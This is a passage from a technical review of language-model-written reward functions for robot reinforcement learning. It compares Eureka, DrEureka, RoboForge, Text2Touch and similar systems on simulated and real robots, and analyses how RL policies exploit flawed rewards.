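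In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash column, which comes from Liu and colleagues, Eureka's rewards beat the human scores on all seven tasks. However, Liu and colleagues trained each final policy for 20,000 epochs and took the human scores from Gao and colleagues instead of retraining on the human rewards. The ant reached 12.35 with Eureka, 12.34 with RF-Agent and 12.47 with MLREF, nearly double the speed in the other papers. Three different searches are unlikely to have reached such similar speeds only by finding better rewards. Longer training is the likelier explanation, and it might have improved the human reward's results too.

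Progress in the search is clearest on the cabinet task. Policies trained with the human-written reward open the drawer about one time in ten, while those trained with the best rewards from Chang and colleagues' R²E and from MLREF open it almost every time (1.00 and 0.997). The R²E paper also reports its baselines, including Eureka, which reached 0.38 with the same model and number of rewards.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

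The two-handed tasks divide more clearly into easy and hard ones. Liu and colleagues ran three search methods on ten of them, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The numbers are success rates averaged over five policies trained on each method's final reward.

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist off a bottle cap | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Throw an object to the facing hand | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
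| Toss an object from palm to palm, arms free | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Swing a two-handled cup | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Toss an object between side-by-side hands | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Bring a kettle's spout to a bucket | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Lift a pot by both handles | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Put an object in a bucket | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Pull a door shut by its handle | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
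| Stack two blocks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

We can learn almost nothing about reward design from the top three rows, because every method found a reward that works. But these tasks are easy only for a capable model. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for the bottle cap task in the same MLREF system, success fell from 0.99 to 0.04.

The kettle and the pot are tasks where the reward decides the outcome. At least one method found a reward that nearly always works, so the learning algorithm is capable of the task, and the other searches missed that reward. Their failures are also uneven. On the pot, Eureka's reward averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over five policies. For numbers between 0 and 1, a spread that large means that most of the policies either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The reward left the result to the luck of the random seed, while MLREF's reward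 gave 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Chang and colleagues saw how hard the pot is to get started on. In their search every reward in the first round scored zero, and only the later rounds, working from those failures, found one that trained a useful policy. (The kettle's perfect score means less than it seems to, since the success check looks only at where the spout is.)

No method passed 0.31 on stacking blocks, but the learning algorithm can learn the task with a suitable reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the human reward has a high success rate there, and RF-Agent matched it after 512 attempts. An 80-reward search with a newer model didn't find a reward that works. In Gao and colleagues' results, the tasks on which Eureka and REvolve fell far behind involve small objects such as cubes and bottle caps, where human rewards succeed often. All the search methods did well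 on larger objects such as kettles and doors, where human rewards succeed less often. An average over both groups can therefore come out at "human level" even though the generated and human rewards do well on different tasks.

On robot arms, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similar division. The researchers tuned their recipe on four Meta-World tasks that still left room for improvement: pushing an object, picking one up and placing it, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. In all four, the arm has to reach an object and then move it in a controlled way, so a reward must get the policy past the first stage without giving it an incentive to stay there.

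Results are weaker for simulated humanoids. In the same study, 9 of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and raters judged all nine movements unnatural. Lee and colleagues used RDA to train humanoid policies that followed written instructions better than Eureka's, but still imperfectly. The scores were 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

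### RoboForge and reference motions

In some recent work, the model can revise more than the reward. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026; not the Li behind R*) describes RoboForge, in which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first writes a reference motion, a planned movement of the whole body over time. The agent sets the path of the torso, the targets for the feet or hands and the angles of a few joints. A solver works out the remaining joint angles, and the system checks the result for collisions and impossible speeds. The policy is then rewarded for staying close to this motion. The agent builds the reward from a library of ready-made tracking terms, returning to the approach of Language to Rewards.

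After training, the agent inspects the policy's behaviour and decides whether the motion or the reward was at fault. It can change either or both before training a new policy from scratch, and it gets at most three trials per task. For a high-stepping walk, it first planned a trot with two feet in the air at once. The trained robot's rear legs kept collapsing, so the agent switched to a gait that lifts one foot at a time and shifts the body over the other three. It revised the motion in 11 of the 19 tasks.

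Li and colleagues compared RoboForge with three alternatives that used the same model. A Eureka-style search revised only the reward. A one-shot version used RoboForge's first motion and reward without revising them. An unguided agent had the training tools but no set procedure. The 19 tasks used four robots, two of which GPT-6 Astra had designed, and 57 people rated videos of the results from 1 to 5.

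| Robot | Eureka-style search | One-shot motion | RoboForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four-legged) | 2.79 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| MicroDuck | 2.01 | 3.30 | 4.03 |
| Ostrich | 2.00 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Gorilla | 1.59 | 3.14 | 3.77 |
| Average | 2.10 | 3.60 | 3.97 |

The reference motion accounts for most of the gap. Adding one raised the average score by 1.50 over the Eureka-style search, with a third of the training. Revising it added another 0.37. The unguided agent scored 3.61, about the same as the one-shot version, and wrote a reference motion in 16 of the 19 tasks without being told to.

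The result is weaker evidence about Eureka than the table suggests. To match RoboForge's training budget, the Eureka-style search wrote only four rewards, two in each of two rounds, where the original wrote 80 per search. If one reward in 20 trains a good policy, as assumed earlier, four attempts would include a good one only 19% of the time. The search also had no benchmark fitness function, so the agent had to write its own evaluation. The comparison therefore shows that even a very strong model cannot reliably write a good reward for these tasks in four tries. The ratings also cover only one policy per method for each task, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

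The tasks also suit reference motions. Each is a way of moving, such as a bow, a handstand, a wave or a "sad walk" with a lowered head, which a planned movement specifies much more directly than a sum of reward terms can. None involves handling an object. To turn a cube in a robot hand with a reference motion, an agent would have to plan when each finger touches the cube and how hard it pushes, and a small error could make the hand drop it. With a reward, the learner can work out those details.

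## From simulation to real robots

A reward search keeps the reward that scores best in the simulator, but that reward can be a bad choice for a physical robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up to Eureka, tested one of Eureka's rewards on a Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. The trained policy reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

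The reward was

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,\|a_t - a_{t-1}\| - 0.25\,\|\omega\|$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $a_t$ is the command sent to the joints at step $t$, and $\omega$ is the speed at which the body rotates. The first term is highest at the target speed, and the other two discourage jerky commands and wobbling. No term covers posture or effort, and the simulated robot had learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground.

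Simulated motors don't overheat and simulated hips don't wear out, so a policy can often score higher by straining the motors or moving unnaturally. A penalty on motor force makes the robot move more cautiously, which tends to slow it down somewhat. A candidate reward without this penalty will therefore usually be selected over one that has it.

Ma and colleagues restate the reward design problem for this setting as

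$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)\big)$$

Training still happens in the simulator $M$, but the fitness $F$ now measures performance in the real world, $M^*$. The designer chooses both the reward $R$ and $\mathcal{T}$, the range of physical conditions the policy encounters in training. Measuring $F_{M^*}$ during the search requires running policies on the robot, so the designer has to anticipate what will go wrong there.

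### Writing safety into the prompt

Ma and colleagues put the safety requirements into the task description, so that GPT-4 could weigh them against speed while writing the reward. They decided against adding penalties to Eureka's finished reward because a person would have to choose the penalties, and one that is too large can teach the robot to do very little. For the Go1, they told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, keep the torso level at a height of about 0.34 metres, and move the legs smoothly while avoiding the joint limits.

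The search then returned a reward with a different structure:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso and $g$ measures its tilt. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the program multiplies its terms, the robot can't make up for bad posture with speed. A robot running at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 14 centimetres too low gets about half the reward, and a robot with any joint past its limit gets none.

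To isolate the effect of the safety wording, Ma and colleagues compared the two rewards without any of the other changes described below.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety wording | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| With safety wording | 1.70 | 1.21 |

Given both rewards, a search that ranks candidates by simulated speed would pick the one whose policy falls over. The safety wording changes which rewards GPT-4 proposes but not how the search ranks them, because the fitness function still measures only how close the robot's speed is to 2 metres per second. The protection therefore lasts only as long as GPT-4 keeps the safety terms in each revision.

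### Choosing the physics to vary

Even with a safer reward, the simulator may be inaccurate. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and the real motors weaker. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which gives each simulated copy of the robot its own friction, mass, motor strength and other properties, drawn at random from set ranges. A policy that walks under all these conditions is more likely to walk under the real ones.

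The ranges are hard to set. If they are too narrow, real conditions may fall outside them. If they are too wide, the policy has to cope with conditions that will never occur, and it may fail to learn or may use far more force than it needs. Engineers usually set the ranges by hand from experience.

DrEureka does this in two steps after the reward search. The first produces what Ma and colleagues call a reward-aware physics prior:

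1. Take the policy that the reward search produced, which has trained only under the default physics.
2. Choose one physical parameter, such as friction, and set it to each of several values across a broad generic range, leaving every other parameter at its default.
3. Run the policy under each value and note whether it still meets a success criterion.
4. Record the lowest and highest values at which it succeeds.
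5. Repeat for the next parameter.

This takes little compute because it trains no new policy, but it tests parameters only one at a time. A robot that can carry 5 extra kilograms with normal motors, and can walk with half-strength motors and no load, may collapse when it carries the load with half-strength motors.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives the recorded limits and decides which parameters to randomize and over what ranges, giving a reason for each. The table lists some of the Go1's parameters at each stage. The last column shows one of 16 sets of ranges that GPT-4 wrote independently.

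| Parameter | Generic range | Range where the policy still worked | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
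| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The generic ranges include absurd values, such as a centre of mass several metres outside the robot's body. The tests removed most of these, but still allowed a friction coefficient of 10, far higher than that of rubber on dry concrete. GPT-4 then narrowed the ranges further, writing in its explanation that bouncing mattered little for running and that small changes in gravity could simulate gentle slopes.

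In this example, GPT-4 cut most of the ranges to half their width or less. A fixed rule that halves every range might have worked nearly as well, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

### Speed on the real Go1

Ma and colleagues trained policies with each of the 16 sets of ranges and ran them on a 5-metre indoor track. For comparison, they used the reward and randomization ranges other researchers had designed for the same robot. The next table also includes versions that kept DrEureka's reward but used ranges chosen in other ways.

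| Configuration | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, full ranges from the tests | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
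| DrEureka's reward, random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's ranges without the tested limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |

The average result of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best policy's result. Each policy had trained under different physics, so their simulated scores were not comparable, and Ma and colleagues could identify the best one only by running all 16 on the robot.

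The sixth row separates the effect of the reward from that of the ranges. With the human-designed ranges, DrEureka's reward gave 1.35 metres per second and the human-written reward gave 1.32, which is no real difference, so DrEureka's lead in speed came mostly from the randomization. In simulation, though, DrEureka's reward trained well with a fixed target speed, while the human-written reward made little progress unless the target rose gradually during training.

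The last row shows that badly chosen ranges can be dangerous. When GPT-4 received only the names of the parameters, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the fault that cuts power to the motors. Ma and colleagues scored the 15 failures as zero, so the average of 0.09 metres per second implies that the remaining policy ran at about 1.4. Fifteen of 16 policies also failed when GPT-4 received the generic ranges instead of the tested ones.

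Ma and colleagues also take this failure as evidence against memorisation. The human-designed ranges were public, so a model that remembered them should have written reasonable ranges without help. This is a good argument that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the ranges, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 remembered anything about the reward.

The DrEureka paper also compares its method with two established ones that adjust the ranges after seeing results from the real robot. Both could try the same number of sets of ranges, 16, and started within the tested limits. The cross-entropy method, which samples ranges and moves toward the ones that worked, reached 1.46 metres per second in 10 hours. Bayesian optimisation reached 1.28 in 20 hours. DrEureka needed 3 hours because it trained all its policies in parallel and didn't need a run on the robot before choosing the next ranges.

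### Turning a cube and walking on a ball

The second test used the LEAP hand, an inexpensive robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The hand had to turn a cube on its palm as far as possible in 20 seconds. It had no camera and no touch sensors, so the policy's only inputs were the hand's current and past joint angles.

| Policy | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
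| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 |

The best policy turned the cube about 2.9 times as far as the human-designed one, or 190% further. The paper's introduction describes this as "nearly 300% more", which would mean almost four times as far. The average policy turned the cube 44% further but dropped it sooner. Results varied so much that many of the 16 policies would have been poor choices.

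This task also had a flaw in the simulator that the reward had to work around. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds for the cube, so a reward that rose with speed would have paid for measurement errors. Ma and colleagues asked for a rotation of about 0.25 radians per second and capped the fitness function at that speed. GPT-4's reward rose in proportion to speed up to 0.25 and then levelled off toward 1.25. (It also had a cap at 2.5, which the term can never reach.)

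For the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball 34 inches across. Nobody had designed a reward or randomization ranges for this before, and the simulator could model only a rigid ball. Ma and colleagues described this mismatch in the prompt for the ranges, and GPT-4 produced wide ones for the ball's friction and bounciness.

In the lab, the robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation, where the randomized conditions were often harsher. A person used a leash to keep the robot within the available space, holding it level so that it wouldn't support the robot's weight. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot stayed up for more than four minutes on grass, pavement and wooden bridges, even as the ball deflated. The outdoor runs are demonstrations, not measurements over many trials, and there is no human-designed policy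 to compare them with. They do show that a difficult new skill can transfer to a real robot when a language model writes the reward and randomization ranges.

GPT-4's reasoning about this reward was no more reliable than in the earlier examples. The first version gave a fixed bonus whenever the robot's body was high enough. GPT-4 changed the bonus to an exponential of the height, so that "the reward gradient is smoother", but it chose a temperature of 10, so standing 10 centimetres higher raised the bonus by only 1%. The bonus was still zero below the threshold. The average task score still rose from 115 to 407, probably more because GPT-4 had also doubled the bonus and made the penalty for jerky movements five times larger.

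### A hand that works by touch

The Go1 reward used familiar quantities such as speed and height, but the task in *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) involved many more. The paper used an Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand, fitted with fingertip sensors that record contact using small cameras. The hand had to hold an object off its palm with its fingertips and rotate it about each of three axes, with the palm facing up and then down.

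Field and colleagues' simulated environment has more than 70 variables, including contact forces, fingertip positions and the object's orientation, compared with around ten in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, the models often wrote code with syntax errors or the wrong variable types, so the researchers replaced Eureka's generic example with a function signature that lists every available variable and its type.

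They also changed how the bonus for success works. In Eureka's setup, as they describe it, the environment adds a fixed bonus $B$ to whatever the model's reward function returns:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{LLM}} + B$$

Generated rewards differ widely in scale. A success bonus $B$ of 10 is worth 20 steps of ordinary reward if the other terms add up to 0.5 per step, but only 2% of one step if they add up to 500. Field and colleagues therefore passed the bonus, and a penalty for dropping the object, to the reward function as variables that the language model could multiply by any factor. In the best rewards, the multiplier on the bonus ranged from 5 for Llama 3.1 to 50 for o3-mini.

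They tested each change separately with five language models. For each combination of prompt and model, they ran five searches, each with five rounds of four rewards, for 100 rewards per combination and 2,000 in total. The table gives the solve rate, which is how often the hand passed a minimum score for completing successive rotations.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
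|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 84% | 28% | 31% | 10% | 16% |
| Adjustable bonus only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Full signature only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eureka's original prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every model needed the adjustable bonus. For Llama and DeepSeek it was enough, and adding the full signature did not improve their solve rates. The other three models needed both changes. A small difference in how the prompt presents the success signal therefore determined whether the search worked, so it is risky to judge a language model's ability from a single prompt.

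The models' best policies performed almost equally well. With both changes, each model's best reward led to between 5.08 and 5.48 full rotations per episode. GPT-4o found working rewards far more often, but that advantage doesn't show when a search returns only its best result.

Each candidate trained for 150 million simulation steps, and the winner for each combination then trained from scratch for 8 billion, about 53 times as long. Field and colleagues did not train the losing rewards for longer to check whether the short trials had picked the right ones.

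The next table compares the best reward from each model with the human-written reward from AnyRotate, an earlier system. Halstead volume is a standard measure of code size, based on the number of operators and operands and how many are distinct.

| Reward | Variables used | Lines of code | Halstead volume | Rotations per episode | Episode length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 66 | 111 | 2,576 | 4.92 | 27.2 |
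| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 370 | 5.48 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 317 | 5.46 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 31 | 211 | 5.41 | 23.7 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 27 | 281 | 5.38 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 994 | 5.26 | 22.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the generated rewards as an order of magnitude shorter and simpler. That roughly fits the number of variables, but the generated programs have between a fifth and two fifths as many lines as the human-written one. Even the line counts overstate the difference, because the human-written function also decides when an episode ends, counts successes and gradually phases in the penalties. The count for the generated rewards also leaves out the environment code that computes their success bonus and drop penalty.

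In simulation, the generated rewards made the hand rotate the object faster but drop it sooner. Based on simulated stability, the human-written reward was the better choice for a real hand.

### From simulated state to fingertips

These policies could not run directly on the real hand because in simulation they received the object's exact position and speed, which the real hand can't sense. Field and colleagues solved this with teacher-student distillation. They recorded runs of the policy that receives the exact state, the teacher, and trained a second policy, the student, to output the same joint commands from only the joint readings and touch signals. Training reduced the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions at each step.

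The student can copy an action only if its own sensors carry enough information to choose it.

Field and colleagues tested three of the five students on the real hand, along with one trained from the human-written reward. Each policy handled ten household objects in six combinations of rotation axis and palm direction, for up to 30 seconds at a time. The table gives the average number of full rotations.

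| Reward | Up, z | Down, z | Up, y | Down, y | Up, x | Down, x | Average | Average time held (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.42 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.78 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

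All three generated rewards beat the human-written one on average, DeepSeek's by 38%. In single conditions, the generated rewards were ahead in only 11 of 18 comparisons. Without the first column, GPT-4o's reward leads by only 0.96 to 0.91. The table has no error bars, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

The rewards ranked differently on the real hand than in simulation. DeepSeek's reward gave the fewest rotations of the five generated rewards in simulation, but the most of the three that ran on hardware. The human-written reward held the object longest in simulation but dropped it soonest in reality. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies had become very sensitive to small changes in contact, which led to drops in simulation because the simulated fingertips are rigid and give abrupt signals. Real fingertips are soft and give smoother signals, which may have let the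 hand feel a slip early and adjust its grip. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

### Newer work and the hardware evidence

Much of the newer work on reward search has stayed in simulation, including the tests of RDA and the BIRD comparison. Lee and colleagues point to a 2026 extension that includes real-world experiments, LocoVLM by Nahrendra and colleagues, which uses vision and language to adapt the walking policies of legged robots. *Prompt-to-Policy* (Chung, Ha and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the loop, with separate agents for different roles and a vision-language model that judges the robot's behaviour. Its software can train policies in the IsaacLab simulator.

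In another 2026 project, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, an AI agent improving the walking of a four-legged robot ported reward terms from openly available code and tuned them instead of writing new ones. This is a sensible shortcut for a robot that has to work outside the simulator. The human-written Go1 reward has 12 terms, nine of which are penalties for things like motor torque, collisions and sudden joint acceleration. Such penalties bring no benefit in a simulated speed test, so a search that starts from nothing is unlikely to find them.

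Detailed comparisons of generated and human-written rewards on real robots are still rare. DrEureka compares them on one model of four-legged robot and one robotic hand, and Text2Touch compares them on a different hand and a single skill.

### What people still did by hand

DrEureka's prompts contain a good deal of engineering knowledge, so Ma and colleagues' description of it as working "without human intervention" is true only of the steps between the prompt and the trained policies. The prompts give the correct height for the Go1's torso, 0.34 metres. The yoga ball prompt includes a warning that the simulator's torque values are very large and a recommendation to scale any penalty on them by about 0.00001. The cube prompt includes the weight of the real cube, 46 grams. Each of these details prevented a mistake that the search could not have detected in simulation.

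People also built the rest of the system around the reward. Other researchers had developed the simulated environments and the controller that ran the Go1 in earlier projects. For the yoga ball task, Ma and colleagues made the simulated motors behave realistically by using a neural network trained on logs from real motors.

Field and colleagues wrote their task description after trying simpler ones, which were unclear, and more detailed ones, which they felt imposed human preferences. They kept AnyRotate's distillation procedure unchanged, along with a hand-designed curriculum that sets a new target each time the object reaches the previous one. Keeping these fixed makes the comparison between rewards cleaner, but the generated rewards then relied on a pipeline that the same laboratory had already got working on the same kind of hand.

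Testing took the most hands-on work. DrEureka cannot predict which of its 16 policies will perform best on the robot, so people had to run them all, including ones that might damage the robot. In the Text2Touch trials, someone had to put the object back in the hand whenever it fell, which is one reason the team tested only two palm directions.

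## How policies exploit generated rewards

A policy can score well without doing what the designer intended. It can exploit the generated reward it trains on, the fitness function that determines which reward the search keeps, or, in some systems, the judge that replaces the fitness function. Fixing one of these often leaves the others just as easy to exploit.

### Hovering near the goal

Suppose a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole, and the generated reward grows as the peg gets closer. Pushing the peg in earns a bonus of 50 points and ends the episode. If the arm instead holds the peg just above the hole for the remaining 400 steps, it earns 0.8 points per step, or 320 points, so it scores higher by not finishing the task.

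Finishing earns 40 + 50 = 90 and hovering earns 40 + 0.8 × 400 = 360, so the best policy under this reward hovers. It would finish only if the finishing bonus were more than 320.

The cube that stops 10 degrees short of its target results from the same kind of mistake. The bonus needed to correct it depends on the episode length and the discount factor, which are set outside the reward code. With 1,000 steps left instead of 400, the bonus would have to exceed 800. With a discount factor of 0.99, 400 steps of hovering are worth about 79 at the moment the arm arrives, and with 0.98 they are worth 40. A bonus of 50 is too small in the first case but large enough in the second. Eureka's first prompt includes neither the episode length nor the discount factor, because it shows the model only the code for the observations.

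The designer can raise the bonus, but then has to recalculate it whenever the episode length changes. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives hovering a reward of −0.2 per step, so the arm gains by finishing early. It also gains by ending the episode any other way, such as by dropping the peg, if a drop ends the episode. Potential-based shaping is safer because an arm that stays in one place earns almost nothing.

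A search usually discards a hovering policy. Its fitness is zero, so any candidate whose arm sometimes inserts the peg beats it, and the flaw wastes one training run. The problem is bigger when someone generates a single reward and trains on it, or when the model makes the same mistake in every candidate.

### What makes a reward hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

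"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A proxy can safely leave out terms only if their combined true reward is no greater than that of any single term it includes.

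A generated reward can rank outcomes in the right order and still favour the worse policy when policies act partly at random, as trained policies usually do. Suppose a task can end in failure, near-success or success, with true values of 0, 5 and 10, and a generated reward gives 0, 9 and 10. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and fails otherwise averages 6 on both scales. A policy that always nearly succeeds gets 5 on the true scale but 9 on the generated one, so training favours it even though it never succeeds.

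Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. By this standard, nearly every dense reward in this field is hackable, including the ones that work. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative, since a reward counts as hackable even if training would never find the harmful change.

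Learners sometimes discover an exploit suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A reward that worked with a weak learner can therefore fail with a better one. In separate experiments by other researchers, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

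*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if its best policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. Average traffic speed, for instance, tracks commuting time under normal driving, but a policy that maximised speed did worse on the true reward than typical drivers. By this test, the hovering arm counts as reward hacking if the base policy sometimes inserts the peg, but not if the base policy never does, because hovering is then no worse.

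*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a proxy reward, and proves that the best policy under the corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. In a reward search, the best policy so far could serve as the reference. The guarantee would still need preferences that reflect the true goal, which an automated search lacks.

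### Walking in circles

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a generated reward that failed in much the same way as the hovering example. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where an agent moves around, picks up objects and opens doors. The environment rewards the agent only for completing the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that added further rewards, and PPO trained the agent on the sum.

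In the DoorKey environment, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. One generated reward function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding.

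The other common fault was getting details of the environment wrong, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt described every action and variable. A few rewards were too small to guide the agent.

To repair such rewards, Wang and colleagues first train for a short probe of 500 episodes and then apply two rules:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model of reward hacking.
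- If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the added reward is too weak.

The model can revise its reward up to three times before a full run of 3,000 episodes. (A further rule for stalled learning needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to these probes.)

In one DoorKey run, the first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key while the door was shut. Waiting for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of probe episodes. The model then removed the waiting bonus and added one for getting further across the room, which raised success to 67%. After two more revisions, the full run reached 99%. The final reward used only one-time bonuses for the key and the door, and a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps.

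The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One generated reward | Generated, then revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

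On the last two tasks, policies did worse with the generated rewards than without them. On DoorKey, the 58.3 is an average over very good and very bad rewards. Wang and colleagues trained policies on five of the generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each, and attributed 96% of the variation in results to the choice of reward, though with a wide margin of error.

The improvement in the fourth column is real, but the warnings may have contributed little to it. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the probe results, without naming any failure, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they restored a fixed list of common failures but not the specific warnings, success recovered to 87.6% and 70.7%, and the remaining gap to the full system was within the noise. In a stricter comparison, they gave the single-reward condition the same detailed prompt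 as the revised one. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was for Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, which went from 84.2% to 99.9%. A small search over four rewards with the same training budget did slightly better than the warnings on both tasks, again within the noise. Telling the model in advance to use one-time bonuses is therefore an easy remedy with decent support, and the diagnostic rules are optional.

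The rules also raise false alarms. Removing the reward-hacking rule on KeyCorridor raised success from 71% to 100%, although each version had only three runs. One likely reason is that the threshold depends on the scale of the reward. In the DoorKey example, the second revision raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 each. An agent that opens the door but has not yet found the goal would collect 1 point and trigger the warning, although it is making real progress. Dividing every reward by ten would stop the warning without changing the best policy.

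The rule failed on two simulated walking tasks that have no definition of success. The success rate was always zero while the average reward was around 2,000, so the system warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by deleting useful terms. Hopper, a one-legged robot, reached a return of 525 with the revised rewards and 882 with the standard reward over the same number of training episodes. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a check on whether the return was falling, which removed the false alarms but did not improve the robots' performance.

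### Too many safeguards

A designer can also add so many protections that the robot has no reason to move. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes this in rewards that Claude wrote for simulated walking robots. One for a humanoid was

$$r = 3.5\tanh(v)\,u\,h + 1.0\,u + 0.8\,h + 0.5\,z - \text{penalties}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $u$ is how upright the robot is, $h$ is how well it faces the right way and $z$ scores its height. The penalties cover bouncing, hopping and crouching, and falling costs 8 points.

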